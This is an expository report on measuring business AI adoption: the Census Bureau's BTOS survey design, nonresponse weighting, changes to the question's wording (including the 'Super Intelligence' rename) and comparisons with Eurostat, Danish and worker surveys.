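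The sector study's 5,862 AI companies equal about 0.4% of the 1.4 million British businesses with at least one employee, while the Census Bureau's latest figure for American businesses that use AI is 25%. The countries and definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. A country with very few AI companies could also use AI everywhere, because its businesses can buy it from abroad.

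The sector study reports that it is increasingly difficult to distinguish AI suppliers that build products on somebody else's AI from companies that only use AI to make their products. The study collected more web data and used language models to sort the cases.

Firm databases are nonetheless good for finding vendors, and better than market maps in several ways. They list millions of companies rather than a page of logos, and users can search them by location, size and line of business. They also show who owns a vendor, which helps a regulator find out who is responsible for a faulty product. An official enforcing New York's hiring law could use one to compile a list of HR software companies in an afternoon. Crunchbase's basic subscription costs $948 a year, according to Kaufman, while buyers report paying $12,000 to $20,000 for one PitchBook seat.

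Using more than one database would lengthen the list. Ewens found that VinSense, which makes crop-management software, was in PitchBook but not in VentureSource. Over half of its funding had come from government grants, so a database that concentrates on venture capital was unlikely to include it. Ewens recommends searching each database widely and working out by hand why their results differ.

The official would then have to ask the vendors which employers in the city use their screening tools. Even if the vendors answered fully, the list would leave out employers that wrote their own screening software and those using a product whose maker had closed.

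## Official business surveys and whom they reach

A statistical agency can avoid both of those gaps by asking employers directly. A hospital group can report using a CV screener it wrote itself, and a landlord can report using a tenant-screening program whose maker has closed. The main American survey of this kind, the BTOS, grew out of one that the Census Bureau set up during the Covid pandemic to follow small firms. Most of its 24 questions are about topics such as revenue, prices and hiring. Since October 2023 the bureau has also asked whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to within six months.

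### How the Census Bureau picks businesses

About 5.8 million American businesses have employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement Section B*. Each year the bureau samples about 1.2 million of them, roughly one in five, from the Business Register, its own list of employers.

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau first divides its list of businesses into strata, or groups that it samples separately. Most strata cover one sector in one state, such as retailers in Ohio. The bureau then sorts the businesses in each stratum by metropolitan area and payroll and picks them at regular intervals down the list, which spreads the sample across cities and across large and small employers. It takes the same proportion of businesses from every stratum.

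The bureau splits the 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. After a year a new sample replaces the old one.

### One reply in ten

Replying to the BTOS is voluntary, and most businesses don't. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, while the survey carried its special AI supplement, the Census Bureau invited all six panels, a total of 1.2 million businesses. About 117,000 replied, or about 19,500 per round. That is a response rate of just under 10%, whereas the bureau had expected at least 30% based on the survey's first two years. The supplement doubled the time needed to about 20 minutes, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even the 10% figure slightly overstates participation, since a business counts as a respondent if it answers a single question.

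Some of the other 90% may never have seen the questionnaire. In a business's first round, the bureau sends an email if it has an email address and a letter otherwise. After that it uses only email, so a firm that ignored the letter presumably receives nothing more. The bureau also counts an undelivered invitation as a refusal unless it has evidence that the business has closed or is out of scope.

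If the businesses that reply resemble those that do not, 19,500 replies are enough to estimate the national adoption rate precisely. With a simple random sample of that size and an adoption rate of 18%, the standard error would be √(0.18 × 0.82 / 19,500), or about 0.3 percentage points. But if non-respondents may differ, the replies alone leave a wide range. When 18% of the tenth that replied use AI, the rate among all the invited businesses could be anywhere from 2% (if no non-respondents use AI) to 92% (if all of them do). Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the adjustment for nonresponse.

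The bureau adjusts for uneven response rates by weighting each reply by the number of businesses it represents. Suppose the bureau invites 100 restaurants, of which 5 reply, and 100 law firms, of which 20 reply. Among those that reply, one restaurant and ten law firms use AI. The raw rate is 11 / 25, or 44%, which mostly reflects the law firms because they sent most of the replies. If each restaurant counts for 20 and each law firm for 5, the rate becomes (20 + 50) / 200, or 35%, which is what the bureau would have found if all 200 had replied in the same proportions.

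The bureau weights replies by state, sector and three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. It adjusts the weights first by state and size and then by sector and size, because combining all three would leave many cells with fewer than ten replies.

Weighting cannot correct for differences between businesses in the same cell. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 small law firms, 200 of which use AI. If 15% of the users and 10% of the others reply, the bureau receives 30 replies from users and 80 from non-users. Users then make up 27% of the replies, and because every reply in the cell gets the same weight, the estimate is 27% instead of 20%. If users were less likely to reply than non-users, the estimate would be too low.

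The direction of the actual error is hard to determine. Firms that are comfortable with online forms may be more likely both to reply and to use AI. But most of the questionnaire is not about AI, so enthusiasm for AI is a weak reason to fill it in. The published standard errors do not include this kind of bias, and the Census Bureau says measuring it would require special experiments or independent data.

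The top size class also includes firms with 25 employees and firms with 25,000, so if the largest firms reply less often than the smaller ones, the weights don't correct for it. The headline rate would barely change, because very large firms are rare, but any rate weighted by employment would give them too little influence.

### Businesses outside the frame

No weight can bring in businesses that had no chance of selection. The bureau excludes several parts of the economy by design.

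| Excluded from the BTOS | A possible AI use that the survey would miss |
|---|---|
| Farms | Cameras that look for sick animals |
| Public administration | Software that picks benefit claims for fraud checks |
| Businesses without employees | A self-employed landlord's tenant-screening service |
| Railways and the U.S. Postal Service | Automated inspection of track |
| Central banks, investment funds and trusts | A fund's trading software |
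| Religious and grant-making organisations | Software that ranks grant applications |
| Private households that employ staff | A camera that monitors a nanny |

The exclusion of farms is easy to overlook because the published results still include an agriculture sector, which consists mostly of forestry, fishing and services to farms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture among the industries that lag in AI use, but the data behind that ranking include no crop or livestock farms.

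Young firms are also missing. The bureau drew the sample in use from July 2025 to July 2026 from the 2023 Business Register. It used newer lists to remove businesses that had closed, but not to add new ones. A company that hired its first employee in January 2024 could not have received a questionnaire until the next sample began in late July 2026, two and a half years later. Start-ups built around AI, some of which screen tenants or triage patients, are probably over-represented among these missing firms.

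The change of sample offers a rough test of how much the missing start-ups affect the national rate. In the bureau's figures, as Kent Applied reproduces them, 21.5% of businesses reported using AI in the old sample's last round, as dated by the bureau's calendar, and 21.8% did in the next round. The rate did not visibly jump when a newer set of firms came in, so the missing start-ups do not seem to distort it much. A regulator interested in the start-ups would still have no information about them.

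The survey includes some other industries but gets few responses from them. The bureau usually draws a separate sample for each sector in each state, but it treats four sectors as single national groups: the part of agriculture that the survey covers, mining and oil extraction, utilities, and the management of companies. It does not sample a larger share of these sectors to make up for their small size. If the country had 6,000 utility firms, the bureau would pick about 1,240 of them, invite about 207 in each round, and hear from about 20 at a 10% response rate. If a fifth of those 20 used AI, the standard error would be 9 percentage points, so an official worried about AI in power grids or water supply could learn very little from a single round.

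### Firms with several locations

Until September 2023, the BTOS covered only businesses with one location. The Census Bureau then added firms with several locations because, although few, they account for most employment, payroll and sales, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025). These firms now make up about 60,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample. The AI question started a month after the change, so every published AI rate includes them.

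Large firms count in the national total but often in nothing more detailed. The Census Bureau leaves firms with locations in more than one state out of the state figures, and firms with locations in more than one sector out of the sector figures. For example, a hospital group with hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina and a separate warehouse classified as transport would count in the national rate but not in either state's rate or the health care rate. A state legislator who wants to know how hospitals use AI would see figures that omit the largest hospital groups.

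### AI use by size, sector and function

The national data show how AI adoption varies with business size. Willison averaged the last six survey rounds before the bureau reworded its question in October 2026. The final round covered the two weeks to 4 October.

| Employees | Share that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
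| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use barely varies with size, and the smallest firms are slightly ahead of the next two groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes a similar J-shaped pattern in last winter's AI supplement. Growth among the smallest firms seems to be more recent, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reported no significant growth since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Because small firms are close to the national average, setting a minimum firm size for a survey matters less than one might expect. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* found that dropping firms with fewer than ten employees has little effect on the BTOS rate.

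Differences between sectors are at least as large. In the round that closed on 3 May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8% nationally and around 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Sector averages can also hide differences within a sector. Health care as a whole is close to the national rate, but Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

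The AI supplement, in which the bureau asked about 15 business functions, has the most useful results for deployment-stage rules. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. The smallest shares use it in distribution, production and sourcing. Most firms that use AI (57%) use it in three or fewer functions.

These are percentages of firms that used AI, which were about 18% of firms at the time. So about 9% of all firms with employees used AI in sales and marketing, the most common function. Much of that use is presumably drafting advertisements and emails. Writing and editing is by far the most common task for which firms' workers use generative AI, at 85%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

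Human resources, one of the survey's 15 functions, is the closest category to the uses of AI covered by New York's hiring law. A firm would tick the same box whether it used AI to draft job adverts or to screen applicants. The Census Bureau considered asking about specific applications within each function but decided against it to keep the questionnaire to a manageable length.

The supplement also offers limited evidence of how much businesses rely on AI output. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 10.1% of AI-using businesses nationally said that AI had replaced a task previously done by an employee, while 16.1% said it had replaced existing software or equipment. The first group is roughly 2% of all businesses with employees. That figure doesn't distinguish a firm that lets software reject job applicants without human review from one that now uses a chatbot to type up meeting minutes.

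Some firms do not know whether they use AI. In North Carolina, 18.9% of businesses said they used AI, 70.7% said they did not and 10.4% did not know. The bureau keeps the "don't know" answers in the denominator. Excluding them would raise the state's rate to 21.1%. The uncertain firms may include many that run specialised software with AI built into it, which is often the kind of software that a safety rule would cover.

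### Longer questionnaires and linked records

The Census Bureau asks for more detail in its Annual Business Survey. The bureau (2026) expects 230,000 respondents to spend an average of an hour and 17 minutes each on it, whereas the BTOS normally takes less than ten minutes. But results from the Annual Business Survey take much longer to come out. ChatGPT appeared at the very end of 2022, and the survey's results for that year were due out only in the autumn of 2024.

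Denmark has tried a different improvement, combining survey answers with government records on each firm. Statistics Denmark, the national statistical agency, surveyed private firms with at least five employees about AI in 2023 and 2024, online and by telephone. It got 2,326 replies to the first survey and 1,907 to the second, response rates of 23.1% and 18.9%. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked the answers to administrative registers that hold every firm's accounts and exports, along with its workers' education, occupations and wages.

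The registers cover both the firms that replied and those that did not. The researchers could therefore estimate how likely each kind of firm was to reply, and weight each reply by the inverse of that probability, so that a reply from a firm with a 20% chance of replying counts as five firms. They could also check the result against all 43,605 eligible firms.

| Average per firm | Firms that replied | After weighting | All eligible firms |
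|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 90 | 38 | 36 |
| Revenue (million kroner) | 375 | 146 | 135 |
| Exports (million kroner) | 171 | 56 | 65 |
| Age (years) | 24.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

Before weighting, the firms that replied were two and a half times as large as the average Danish firm and exported more than twice as much. Weighting removes nearly all of the difference in size, though it overshoots on exports and age. It also lowers the firms' average score on an 18-point index of digital technology use from 12.5 to 11.7, so the firms that replied were more digital than Danish firms in general. Unweighted, the survey would probably have overstated AI adoption. The registers contain no digital index, however, so nobody can check whether 11.7 is right. (The paper gives a population figure, but it is identical to the one for unweighted respondents.)

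Even with this much information, two firms that look the same in the registers can differ in whether they use AI and whether they answer surveys. The Danish questionnaire was about AI and digitisation, so it may have attracted firms interested in the subject more than the BTOS does. As a check, Pulito and colleagues separately surveyed workers drawn from the population register, and their reports of AI use closely matched the firms'. That is reassuring, but the worker survey also had a response rate of about 20%, and keen AI users may have been more willing to answer both surveys.

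The registers also help identify likely users among firms that nobody surveyed. The researchers measured each workforce in 2022, before the adoption they were studying, and found that firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar technologies, while generative AI was more common where more workers had degrees in other subjects. A Danish regulator could use such patterns to decide which unsurveyed firms to inspect first. The survey sample is small, however. Statistics Denmark drew firms from 18 industries and five size classes, and the 2024 survey averaged only 21 replies for each of the 90 combinations.

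The Census Bureau could easily adopt part of this method. It has payroll data for every business in its sampling frame and sorts businesses by payroll when drawing the sample, but its published nonresponse adjustment uses only state, sector and the three size classes.

### What the bureau may publish

The bureau also limits the detail that outsiders can see. US law makes each firm's answers confidential, so a regulator cannot obtain a list of the firms that said they use AI. The bureau also suppresses any BTOS estimate with a standard error above half of the estimate. This rule most affects rare uses, and a new and risky use of AI is likely to start out rare. Suppose 100 firms in one sector of a state reply. If 20% of them use AI for some purpose, the standard error is 4 points and the bureau can publish the figure. If 2% do, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is more than half of the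 estimate, so the bureau withholds the figure.

On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, banned its statisticians from using "noise infusion" to protect confidentiality (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). Noise infusion means making small random changes to published figures so that nobody can work out an individual answer. Without such protection, if a county has only two hospitals, one could subtract its own staff from the published total and learn how many people the other employs. The agencies must now rely mainly on suppressing figures and on coarsening them, such as by rounding or merging categories. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the bureau's leadership said the aim was to maintain public trust in statistics, since noise is hard to explain to users. Jarosz and colleagues expect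 users to lose detail, especially for small areas.

The BTOS will probably lose little under the order. The order covers it as an experimental product, but the Census Bureau says it already protects the survey's data with rounding and suppression. County Business Patterns, the bureau's annual counts of establishments and jobs by county and industry, are at greater risk. The bureau has used noise to protect them, and its leaders have said the change will affect what they can release. An official who knows that a quarter of clinics use AI needs a count of clinics to estimate how many a local rule would affect, and that count may become less detailed or no longer be published.

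Working papers are exempt, even when the bureau's own economists write them. Detailed AI results may therefore increasingly appear in papers such as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rather than in the regular tables, and their timing would depend on how fast the researchers work.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed repeating the supplement and adding three of its AI questions to the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The three questions cover the use of generative AI and its effects on the total number of employees and on new employees. None covers which business functions use AI, so that information would still come only from the supplement.

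## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The Census Bureau has worded its AI question three ways since the autumn of 2023. The table uses the wordings Willison found in the bureau's files. The rates for the earliest wording come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the other rates come from Kent Applied.

| When the bureau asked | What it asked about | Examples in the question | Share that said yes |
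|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 to 5 October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition | 3.7% at first, about 10% at the end |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | The same four | 17.3% at first, 24.6% at the end |
| Since 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function | Data analysis, marketing, product design, coding, customer service, forecasting, pricing, quality control | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

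An official who treated these figures as a single series would wrongly conclude that AI use in American business nearly doubled in autumn 2025.

### From production to any business function

According to Allen, the Census Bureau chose the words "producing goods or services" to capture only significant uses of AI. The bureau contrasts such uses with simple tasks like drafting emails, so a baker who used a chatbot only to reword a notice for the shop window should have answered no.

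The bureau interviewed respondents and learned that many read the question differently, according to findings Kharazian quotes in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some did not think their business produced goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no but later mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or through tools inside their ordinary software. A New York employer whose software rejected half of all applicants could have answered no in good faith, because hiring staff does not produce goods or services. The old question therefore missed the kind of use that the city regulates.

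In November 2025 the bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question about AI use and kept the four examples. The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17.3%, and the bureau started a new series.

A small part of the rise was probably real, but nothing outside the survey suggests that use nearly doubled. A federal government shutdown stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November, so eight weeks separate the last round with the old wording from the first with the new wording. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend to the old series and found AI use growing by 4.4 percentage points a year from about August 2024. At that pace, eight weeks would add 0.7 points, or about a tenth of the jump. Ramp's measure, based on its customers' payments, rose by 1.6 points in December 2025, its largest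 monthly rise since April.

Among the five large industries Allen compared, the relative jump was smallest in professional services (law, accounting, engineering and similar work), where the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, and largest in manufacturing, where it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%. These figures imply that the rate went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI could already say yes under the old question because it was using AI to produce a service, while a furniture factory that used AI only for its advertising had to say no until November 2025. The old wording thus exaggerated how far factories lagged behind, since the rate in professional services was nearly five times that in manufacturing under the old question and less than three times under the new one.

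No single multiplier can correct the old sector rates. The national rate grew by a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the old sector rates by 1.7 gives 38% for professional services, which is too high, and 8% for manufacturing, which is too low.

The reported share of firms using AI changed more among large firms than nationally. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison puts it at around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart in which large firms' AI use seemed to be falling. The old series ended a month later, so nobody could find out whether the dip would have lasted.

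The change also affects other survey results, because it altered which firms count as AI users. Tabarrok compares two occasions on which the bureau asked how AI had affected the number of people a business employed. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% said that AI had reduced it, and two years later 2.0% did. Over that period, the share of firms counted as AI users rose from about 5% to about 18%, and many of the newcomers presumably used AI only lightly, which may have lowered the percentage reporting a reduction. If only AI users answered, as seems likely, the share of all firms reporting a reduction rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%. Both shares are tiny, which supports Tabarrok's general point that few firms had seen any effect on jobs, but they don't show that AI is reducing employment at fewer firms than before.

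### Eurostat's list of eight technologies

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a business survey that covers 32 countries and leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The survey lists eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and the generation of text, and asks whether the firm uses any of them, rather than asking one general question about AI. Use for any business purpose counts. In 2025, 20% of EU firms reported using at least one, up from 8% in 2023. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%.

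Compared with these figures, the BTOS rate of 7% for early 2025 made American firms look well behind European ones. According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took such low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among American firms. But surveys of workers showed more AI use in the United States than in Europe.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this contradiction to the wording. Eurostat also asks firms what they use AI for, so its data contain both a broad measure and a narrow one. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and financial control, and only 21% in production. About 4% of all EU firms therefore use AI in production, which is the nearest equivalent to the old American question. On that measure, the US rate was higher than the EU's, and only Austria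 and Sweden had higher rates than the US.

The researchers then estimated what the United States would have reported if it had asked Eurostat's broader question. Across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other. Applying this relationship to the 7% of American firms that use AI in production gives 34%, about the same as the Netherlands.

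The new BTOS question, introduced a few months after that estimate's base period, gave 17%. The wording change closed part of the gap but left 17 points unexplained. Bick and colleagues' projection rises to 45.4% if it starts from the 10% measured in autumn 2025, and the unexplained part rises to 28 points.

Their main explanation is that the BTOS still relies on one general question with a few examples. Someone who answers no to a question about "AI" may see speech recognition on a list and realise that the firm uses it every day. (The difference in minimum firm size explains little.) The bureau's own AI supplement partly supports their explanation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 23% of the same firms reported that their workers used it for specific tasks such as writing, document analysis or searching for information.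 Some of the 5 percentage points added by the more detailed questions may reflect workers who use AI without the firm having adopted it, which a longer list of technologies would not necessarily reveal.

The two-week window probably matters too. A firm that uses AI only to prepare its yearly accounts can truthfully answer no in most rounds.

There are also reasons to think 34% is too high. The old American question included services, while Eurostat treats production as one purpose among several. An advertising agency that wrote its clients' adverts with AI would have said yes to the old BTOS question, because it was producing a service, but it might have ticked marketing in Eurostat's survey. If many American firms were in this position, the 7% already included uses that the European multiplier counts again. The sector figures also suggest that 34% is too high, because the broader wording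 multiplied the rate by about 1.5 in professional services and 2.6 in manufacturing, far below the European multiplier of about five.

A fivefold ratio also cannot hold as AI spreads, since every firm would have to be a user once 20% used AI in production. The projection from 10% is especially doubtful because nearly every European country reported less than 10% for production. Bick and colleagues are probably right that the BTOS misses many users, but their method cannot establish how many.

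### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Three weeks later, the Census Bureau changed the BTOS question, citing the order.

The order changes the name but, for now, not which systems it covers. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), SI includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Existing laws and regulations keep the old term. However, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so the draft was due by 28 November.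 If Congress adopts a definition with a different scope, the bureau may have to change the question again, and that change would affect which systems count.

The new name could also mislead respondents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still say AI. The owner of a dental practice might not think of a program that sends appointment reminders as superintelligence. The question explains in brackets that SI was formerly called AI, but respondents may skim that part.

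So far the national results show little sign of confusion. In Kent Applied's table, which matches the 19.8% the bureau published in May, the rate went from 24.6% in the last round with the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0%. With about 19,500 replies, the usual number last winter, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.44. The 0.4-point fall is smaller than that and could easily be due to chance, especially since the bureau weights replies unequally, which probably makes the actual standard errors somewhat larger. The rate had also fallen between rounds five times in the previous eleven months, once by 1.4 points.

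Health care fell much further, from 27.6% to 24.6%, before recovering slightly to 25.3%. The survey gets fewer replies from a single sector than from the whole country, so a sector's rate varies more. Across the 23 round-to-round changes before the rewording, the health care rate moved up or down by at least 2.7 points six times, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 1.7 points. A 3-point fall is therefore large but not extraordinary. Part of the fall also reflects a high starting point, since the rate had just jumped by 2.8 points. The rate averaged 25.0% over the last six rounds with the old name, which is between the two later figures.

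The survey's design allows each panel of firms to be compared with itself, which removes differences between panels. The firms invited in late October had last received the question 12 weeks earlier, at the end of July, when it was still about AI.

| Panel | Share using AI, question about AI | Share using SI, 12 weeks later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to see the new name, all sectors | 21.8% | 24.2% | +2.4 |
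| Second to see the new name, all sectors | 22.4% | 25.0% | +2.6 |
| First to see the new name, health care | 23.5% | 24.6% | +1.1 |
| Second to see the new name, health care | 24.0% | 25.3% | +1.3 |

In the previous sample, when the name stayed the same, this comparison gave national increases of 0.2 to 2.4 points. The increases of 2.4 and 2.6 points with the new name therefore do not suggest that it made people less likely to report using AI. But AI use had been rising faster since the summer. A straight line through the six rounds before the change predicts 25.1% and 25.7%, which is 0.9 and 0.7 points more than the survey found. A line through all the rounds since late February predicts 24.5% and 24.9%, close to what the survey found. The new wording may therefore have lowered the national rate by up to about a point, or not at all.

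Health care's lead over the national rate averaged 1.8 points in the six rounds before the change, then fell to 0.4 and 0.3 points in the two rounds after it. Two rounds are too few to separate this drop from noise, particularly as the lead had already been narrowing.

The bureau changed the examples at the same time as the name, so even a flat rate would not show that the new name had no effect. The old examples were technologies, and none mentioned generative AI. The new ones are mostly business tasks, such as forecasting, pricing and generative SI for marketing or coding, and they probably remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The strange name could have reduced the number of reported users while the better examples raised it by about as much. Reported use may rise more in some sectors than others, since the quality control example is likely to remind manufacturers of their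 own uses, while no example comes from medicine.

The method of invitation also changed when the new wording started. Firms in the sample that began in July were then entering their second round, when the bureau stops sending letters. Firms that respond to email may be more likely to use AI, which would have raised the rate.

### Asking both wordings at once

A statistical agency can measure the effect of a change in wording by splitting a sample at random and asking each half a different version of the question in the same survey round. The two halves contain similar firms and answer at the same time, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. The agency can then use that difference to link the old series to the new one, a step called bridging.

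The BTOS is large enough to compare two wordings by splitting a single panel. If the bureau had done this in November 2025, it would have had about 9,750 replies to each version. With rates near 10% and 17%, the difference of about 7 points would have had a standard error of about 0.5 points. A split in October 2026 would have had a standard error of about 0.6 points in one round, small enough to detect an effect of about one point. Splitting all six panels would have reduced the standard error to about 0.25 points.

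The comparison is less precise for a single sector. If a tenth of the replies come from health care, the standard error in one round is about 2 points, and the bureau would need the full 12 weeks to learn much. Separating the effect of the new name from that of the new examples would require four versions of the question, since each name would have to appear with each set of examples.

The bureau describes no such split in its methodology, last updated in June 2026, and seems not to have run one in October either. The executive order left it little time, and perhaps little freedom to keep asking half of the sample about AI. It had more choice in 2025, when it originally planned to leave the regular AI question unchanged and put the broader questions in the supplement. If it had done so, more than 100,000 replies would have included answers to both the narrow and the broad questions, although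 answering one may influence the answer to the other.

The bureau still has the data to roughly link answers to the old and new questions. When the shutdown began, its July 2025 sample had completed exactly one full cycle of six panels, so every firm in it had received the old question once, and most then received the new one. Many must have answered both. The bureau could count how many of these firms switched from no to yes, allowing for real growth between the two questionnaires, which were 12 weeks apart for three panels and 24 weeks apart for the three that missed a turn during the shutdown. It will be able to do the same for the change of name, because by 10 January 2027 it will have invited every panel in the current sample under both names. Outsiders cannot do this work because individual answers are confidential.

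A multiplier for converting results from the old wording to the new is most reliable close to the date of the change. Applying the 1.7 multiplier from November 2025 to the 3.7% figure from autumn 2023 gives about 6%, but this assumes that marketing, hiring and accounting made up the same share of AI use when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Chatbots have probably made these office uses a larger share of AI use since then, so 6% is probably too high.

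### Continuity or a better question

People inside the Census Bureau disagreed about the 2025 change. Kharazian spoke to a bureau economist who had opposed it because the bureau would no longer be able to track the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Poleg's analysis had to stop at October 2025 because of the lost series, so it shows that adoption sped up in 2024 but not whether that pace lasted.

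Kharazian supports the change. Some critics object that the broader question picks up weaker uses of AI. Kharazian replies that finance, sales and customer service make up a large share of American work and that AI is already changing those jobs. Ramp has a commercial interest because it publishes a rival measure that was several times the official rate, and Kharazian had argued for nearly a year that the official rate was too low. The bureau's interviews are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

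The broader question does count more trivial uses, as critics say, such as a firm using AI to write birthday messages to its staff. But the old question counted firms only if AI helped to make what they sold, and AI can harm other people whether or not it is used that way. The old question counted a design studio that made posters with AI and could leave out an employer that used AI to decide whom to hire.

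The broader question is better for deciding whom a safety rule should cover, and that justifies losing the trend. But the bureau could have lost much less of it by asking half of a single panel the old question for one more round.

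## Why firms, workers and executives give different answers

Surveys can also disagree because different people answer them. Allen, of the US Federal Reserve Board, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the BTOS, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), whose respondents are mostly senior managers, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

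Crane, Green and Soto (2025) found similar gaps in the earlier surveys they reviewed in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*. Rates of AI use ranged from 5% to about 40% among firms and from 20% to 40% among workers.

### Who answers each survey

The Census Bureau sends the BTOS questionnaire to a business, and someone there answers for the whole business. At a ten-person firm, that person is probably the owner or the bookkeeper, who can see what everyone does, but at a hospital group it may be someone in the finance office who has never visited the radiology department.

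In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers answer only for themselves. Its designers aim for a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64, and usually get 5,000 to 6,000 responses to the questions on generative AI. They ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and count any amount of use. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers said yes, 35.2% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it daily that week. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the overall rate reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. A radiologist whose software flags suspicious scans but generates nothing should answer no, so the survey misses much of the AI that a health regulator would worry about.

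The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the SBU, a monthly online panel. About 70% of its respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In November 2025 the bank gave respondents a list of seven kinds of AI, including text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, and robotics, and asked which their firm used. A firm that ticked any of them counted as a user. The bank received 1,032 responses.

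### How much weighting explains

Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason for the gaps. The BTOS rate is firm-weighted, and most American firms are tiny, while the SBU rate is employment-weighted and larger firms make up far more of its sample.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of BTOS replies | Share of US employment | Share of SBU replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
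| 1–49 | 95% | 89.6% | 26.6% | 38.2% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 2.2% | 56.2% | 27.4% |

Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms and provide 56.2% of employment, so their answers barely affect a firm-weighted rate but carry more than half the weight in an employment-weighted one. Weighting by employment gives a higher rate because larger firms are more likely to use AI. In autumn 2026, BTOS rates were about 23% for firms with fewer than 50 employees and 27.9%, 33.5% and 40.7% for the three larger size classes.

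- Firm-weighted: 0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23%
- Employment-weighted: 0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 = 34%

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* makes this adjustment firm by firm, which raises the rate from 18% to 32% for the months that Allen compared. The question about workers' tasks gives 23%, or 41% with employment weights.

| BTOS figure, November 2025 to January 2026 | Rate | Points below the SBU's 78% |
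|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function, firm-weighted | 18% | 60 |
| The same, employment-weighted | 32% | 46 |
| Firms whose workers use AI for tasks, employment-weighted | 41% | 37 |

Weighting therefore narrows the 60-point gap by 14 points, or about a quarter, and asking about tasks narrows it by another 9. The remaining gap may be a little under 37 points, because some firms use AI in a business function without any worker using it for tasks, so a count of firms that do either would be above 41%.

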